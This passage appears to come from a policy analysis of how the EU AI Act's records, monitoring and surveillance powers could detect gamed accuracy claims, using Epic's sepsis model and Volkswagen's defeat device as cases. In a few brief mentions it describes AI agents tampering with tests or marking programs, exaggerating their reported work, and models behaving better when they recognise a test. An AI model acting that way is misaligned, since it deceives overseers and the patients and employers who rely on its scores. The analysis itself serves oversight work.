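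The test records in Annex IV can show how many attempts there were. An assessor can compare the date the provider set its metric with the date of the first test report, then count the runs. A provider that reports only one of twenty runs has an incomplete file, though the assessor might not be able to tell. Gaps in the numbering of model versions, or test data that appear in no report, would be reasons to ask about missing runs.

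The amendment lets small and medium-sized enterprises with no partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the Act previously reserved for microenterprises. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts. If the guidelines allow simpler records of test runs, selective reporting will be harder to detect.

Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. The amendment opened such testing, outside special supervised schemes, to products under Section A of Annex I as well as Annex III systems. A trial in ordinary clinics or homes could expose a shortcut nobody had thought of, but one site may not be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first at the offices of its developer, Anthropic. At the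 Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the expected accuracy. If the melanoma company has found that its detector fails without a ruler, it must disclose this. If it never tested the detector without one, it might argue that the circumstance was not known. A neighbouring provision is harder to avoid because it covers any "known *or* foreseeable" circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A missed cancer is a risk to health, and the chest X-ray studies made such failures foreseeable.

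That second provision doesn't cover purely commercial losses. If an agent exaggerates how many referees it has contacted and the employer merely wastes money, the provider has to disclose the problem only as something that affects accuracy.

The instructions must also, "when appropriate", include results for specific groups and information about the test data. If a hospital learned that all the test scans came from one site, it could ask for a trial on its own patients before buying. But the provider is the first to judge whether including that information is appropriate, and providers whose information would put off buyers have the most reason to omit it.

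The table below shows how well each document or power could expose the four kinds of gaming. "Likely" means a competent assessor would probably find the problem through ordinary use of the document or power. "If someone looks" means the evidence is available, but someone has to suspect a problem or do extra work. "No" means the document or power could not reveal the problem on its own. The last three rows apply only when a notified body takes part.

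| Document or power | Bad metric or proxy label | Shortcut | Interference with the test | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared metric and level, Article 15(3) | If someone looks: simple arithmetic exposes classification accuracy for a rare disease, but not a proxy label | No: the shortcut earns a high score on the test data | No: copied answers count as correct | No: a lucky result looks like any other |
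| Other instructions for use, Article 13 | If someone looks: the stated purpose may not match what the metric measures | If someone looks: a single source of test data is a warning sign, if disclosed | No: instructions do not include records of the agent's actions | If someone looks: results by group or site may be much lower than the main figure |
| Metrics and thresholds set in advance, Article 9(8) | If someone looks: they must suit the purpose, so an assessor can challenge them | No: the model passes an early threshold as easily as a late one | No: copied answers pass any threshold | Likely: dates show whether the metric came after the results, if the records are complete |
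| Technical documentation, Annex IV | Likely: the provider must justify the metric and state what the system optimises for | If someone looks: the file describes where the data came from, but may not mention the marker | If someone looks: test logs may show what the agent did | Likely: the file must contain all test reports |
| Provider's own assessment, Annex VI | If someone looks: the people who chose the metric may not question it | If someone looks: the provider has the data and the model, but little incentive to search | If someone looks: staff can read the agent's records | No: the provider already knows, and no outsider reads the file before sale |
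| Access to data, Annex VII | If someone looks: an assessor can ask what the labels record and recheck a sample | If someone looks: an assessor can count markers or rulers | No: the data do not show how the agent reached its answers | If someone looks: test data missing from the reports suggest discarded results |
| Further tests, Annex VII | If someone looks: the tester must measure the real outcome, such as health instead of cost | Likely: performance falls on cases without the shortcut, if the body orders such a test | Likely: the score falls when the agent cannot reach the answers or the marking program | If someone looks: a three-point exaggeration takes about 1,000 fresh cases to detect |
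| Access to the model, Annex VII | No: the parameters do not show whether the labels were right | If someone looks: internal activity may point to the feature the model uses | If someone looks: internal activity may show that the model recognises a test | No: the model contains no record of discarded tests |

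## Monitoring after the system is in use

Once a system is on sale, clinics and employers use it on cases that the provider did not choose. If its test score came from a shortcut or luck, their records may show it. The Act therefore requires providers and deployers to monitor the system and lets authorities intervene. Monitoring works best when someone eventually finds out whether the system's outputs were correct, which doesn't happen in many high-risk uses.

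### Who watches and who tells whom

The provider has the main duty to monitor a high-risk AI system in use. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider evaluate whether the AI system still meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. The provider describes the monitoring in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

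The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, the provider that chose the declared metric will also largely choose what to monitor.

Deployers have a narrower duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a clinic must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the clinic has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and stop using the system. But the provider writes the instructions, and if they cover only crashes and blurred images, the clinic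 may never count missed cancers. The clinic must also keep the automatic logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months. A melanoma that the detector misses in January may not be found until a year later, after a clinic that keeps logs for only six months has deleted the relevant one.

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities. The duty to tell the authorities therefore doesn't cover purely commercial losses.

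Serious incidents have their own procedure. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition, which covers malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for a melanoma detector, because a missed melanoma harms the patient only through the treatment the doctor then fails to give. The Commission published the draft with a reporting form and took comments until 7 November 2025, although the Act had set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance.

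According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a critical infrastructure failure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule could preserve evidence of a shortcut that a software update would erase. For medical devices, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights law, so the melanoma company would report a death under medical device law.

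A single incident is weak evidence about whether a system meets its declared level of accuracy, since a detector with 90% recall should miss one melanoma in ten. At a clinic that sees five melanomas a year, a detector that finds only 60% would miss two on average, but one that finds 90% would also miss two or more in about one year in twelve, so the clinic can't reliably tell them apart from a year's cases. If the provider pooled results from 40 such clinics, it would see about 80 misses among 200 melanomas with the weaker detector and about 20 with the better one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The provider is usually the only party that can pool these results, and it learns of the misses only if the clinics find and report them.

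The deployer's duties start on the same delayed dates as Article 15, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. Both probably have little practical effect until the requirements that monitoring is meant to check also apply.

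### When monitoring exposes a gamed score

Monitoring is good at exposing selective reporting, because luck on one test set doesn't carry over to new cases. Detecting a three-point exaggeration takes about a thousand cases with known outcomes, which a widely used product can soon supply.

Monitoring can also expose a shortcut when the system is used somewhere the shortcut fails, sometimes without anyone needing a diagnosis to see it. If rulers appear as often as in the original example and 5% of the photographed moles are melanomas, the ruler detector will flag about 9% of photographs, and none at a clinic that owns no rulers. A provider that tracks the share of flagged photographs at each site would notice within days, but one that tracks only a yearly average across all sites might not.

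However, if every customer places rulers beside suspicious moles, the detector will keep its good score as long as they continue to do so. A system's score will also stay good if the monitoring plan measures the declared metric against the same proxy label as before. The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need would have kept predicting cost well each year while missing the same patients.

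A tool's score against a proxy label can even rise once the tool is in use. The hiring tool in earlier examples agrees with recruiters 95% of the time when they decide independently. Once recruiters see its recommendation first, some will defer to it. If they defer in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 97.5%, and monitoring under the plan would show an improvement although the tool hasn't changed.

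### Outcomes nobody observes

An employer might track job performance instead of agreement with recruiters, but it can observe the performance only of the people it hires. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants, the employer hires the top 100, and 80 of them do well. The tool's precision is 80%, but the employer doesn't know how many of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well. Without that information, nobody can calculate recall or judge whether the tool helped.

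The same 80 successes fit very different tools:

| Rejected applicants who would have done well | Suitable applicants among all 1,000 | Recall | Successes from hiring 100 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 8 |
| 120 | 200 | 40% | 20 |
| 720 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| 900 | 980 | 8% | 98 |

The tool found every suitable person in the first row, did no better than random selection in the third, and did worse than random selection in the last. Classification accuracy ranges from 98% in the first row to 8% in the last. More hiring rounds would not narrow these ranges, because every round leaves out the same kind of person.

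The employer could narrow them by hiring a few rejected applicants at random. If 24 of 30 did well, the true success rate among rejected applicants would probably lie between 63% and 90%, and the tool would be adding little or nothing. If only 4 did well, the rate would probably be between 5% and 30%, and the tool would be worth its price. Thirty people are enough to tell these two cases apart, but few employers will want to hire that many people whom their own software rated poorly. A fresh expert review of some rejected applications would cost less but give weaker evidence.

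The problem is milder in medicine. Doctors take biopsies mostly from moles that look suspicious or that the detector flags, so a cancer that the detector misses may go unrecorded for months. But the cancer is usually diagnosed eventually, and a cancer registry can link it to the earlier photograph. There is no comparable record for a rejected applicant who would have done the job well. The Act does not expressly require providers to obtain the missing outcomes by either route.

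### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model that warned hospitals which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, using only scores that the model had produced before sepsis began. At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. The model flagged only 183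 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning the cut-off changes the number of alerts but not the AUROC, so it cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and the company's figures. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap.

The model may also have relied on doctors' existing suspicions. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which clinicians often give because they already suspect an infection. Such an order predicts sepsis very well in old records but gives the doctor who wrote it no new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospital stays, also at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.62 when they included all scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they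 also excluded scores from after clinicians had shown signs of suspecting it. Some drop is expected because the early hours are harder for any model, but 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies of the first model, so in at least one study the model performed as well as Epic had reported. A hospital could not have known in advance which result it would get.

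Epic released a second version in 2022, which it adapts to each hospital's past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, in each case using data collected after the new model went live. The old model ran silently in the background. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the two compared as follows:

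| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were reasonably accurate. The team also repeated the test using only data from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the second version probably relies much less on clinicians' suspicions.

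The result still depends on which alerts count as correct and which patients are included. If each score has to predict sepsis within the next four hours, instead of at any point in the visit, the share of correct alerts drops to between 2% and 4%. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they had been counted as misses, the model would have caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Leaving them out is defensible, because a warning has little value when a patient arrives already septic, but a buyer who reads only "60%" would not know about the exclusion.

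A model already in use can also affect the outcomes used to check its accuracy. The study counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the alert look correct by helping the patient meet the definition. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change at any site after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

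Detection did not lead to a quick withdrawal of the original model. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. Michigan was able to find and publish the weakness because it had the records, statisticians and independence to do so. Wong and colleagues observe that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. In the EU, a similar finding would give the provider reason to act under Article 20, and a hospital that saw a danger to patients would have to stop using the tool.

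### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that met a numerical limit in testing but exceeded it in use. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved cars by running them on laboratory rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In this test, Volkswagen's cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides, a diesel pollutant that harms the lungs.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The engineers fitted portable instruments to the exhausts of three cars and drove them in cities, on hills and on motorways. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to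 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, which showed that the instruments worked and that a diesel car could comply.

The road test revealed the gap but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update at the end of 2014. California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the cause only in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next models without an explanation. The cars' software used signals such as steering movement, speed and air pressure to recognise the laboratory test, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

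The EU had banned such software since 2007. Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature to change how the emission controls work, and makes them less effective in normal use. The regulation allows narrow exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that software which improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device. The ban was in force throughout the fraud, but the official test could not detect a breach because the software was built to pass it.

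European regulators were already preparing road tests before the scandal, because measurements had shown for years that diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The EU adopted the rules in 2016 and applied them to new models from September 2017. A car now has to drive in town, on country roads and on a motorway with portable instruments attached. The first road limit was 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, and the EU has since tightened it.

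The comparison applies to AI in one important respect. The laboratory figures were accurate, repeating the laboratory test would have confirmed them, and measurement in ordinary use exposed the problem without anyone reading the source code. The ruler detector would likewise pass its test and fail in ordinary use. A language model that behaves better when it recognises a test is an even closer parallel.

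The most obvious difference is intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to recognise the test, whereas nobody at the melanoma company designed the detector to rely on rulers. A ban on designing such features would not cover behaviour that a model learned in training. The Act's requirement to perform consistently works better here because it applies to the result, regardless of motive.

The other difference matters more for detection. An instrument in the exhaust measures nitrogen oxides in grams, the law sets a limit in the same unit, and everyone agrees on what the number means. No instrument measures whether a rejected applicant would have done well, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy. A melanoma detector falls in between, because a biopsy can settle most cases. Road testing therefore has a close counterpart for systems whose predictions a laboratory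 or a later event can confirm, and a much weaker one in hiring, education or the allocation of benefits.

### Whether authorities could run such tests

On paper, market surveillance authorities have most of the access they need. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they have full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, where they need it for their work. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity, and only after tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. Volkswagen's case suggests that this order is sensible, because the road test came first and examining the software later explained the result.

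The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity and test them, a power that suits AI well. An authority could sign up for a hiring tool as an ordinary customer and submit pairs of CVs that differ in one word. It would not need data on job outcomes, and the provider could not prepare for the test. Testing the sepsis model, however, would require thousands of patient records with reliable diagnoses. Deployers must cooperate with authorities, but a hospital that has never linked its alerts to outcomes has no useful data to give them.

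If a test shows harm, the authority may not have to prove a breach. The European Commission's *Article 82* page covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must require the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews whether the measure is justified. This could matter for a proxy label. Even if a company persuaded an authority that predicting cost was an accepted method and that it had declared its accuracy correctly, the authority could still order a change because the sickest patients were losing care. For products such as medical devices, the product law's own procedures apply instead if they protect people equally well.

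Staffing seems to be the weaker point, given the delay in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament and Council required adequate resources for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but made this subject to the normal budget process.

The AI Office supervises many of the systems that are hardest to test, including most that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order access and explanations, make a company preserve data, and appoint outside experts. A company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But if an employer uses a hiring agent from a large model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer while a national authority supervises the employer. If the national authority suspects the developer of breaking the rules, it has to ask the AI Office to act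 and may wait four months to hear whether it will. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this division could delay intervention, and that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee agents.

The tests need not be expensive. The West Virginia study cost less than $100,000, and the Michigan team used records its hospital already held. An authority with a few competent statisticians and a cooperative hospital could repeat the Michigan study. Choosing which of many products to test is harder, because incident reports mainly cover harms that somebody has already noticed and traced to the system.

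After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the EU set a minimum for vehicle testing. Since 2020, it has required each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered in the previous year. The AI Act sets no such minimum, so an authority could go a whole year without testing a single high-risk system.
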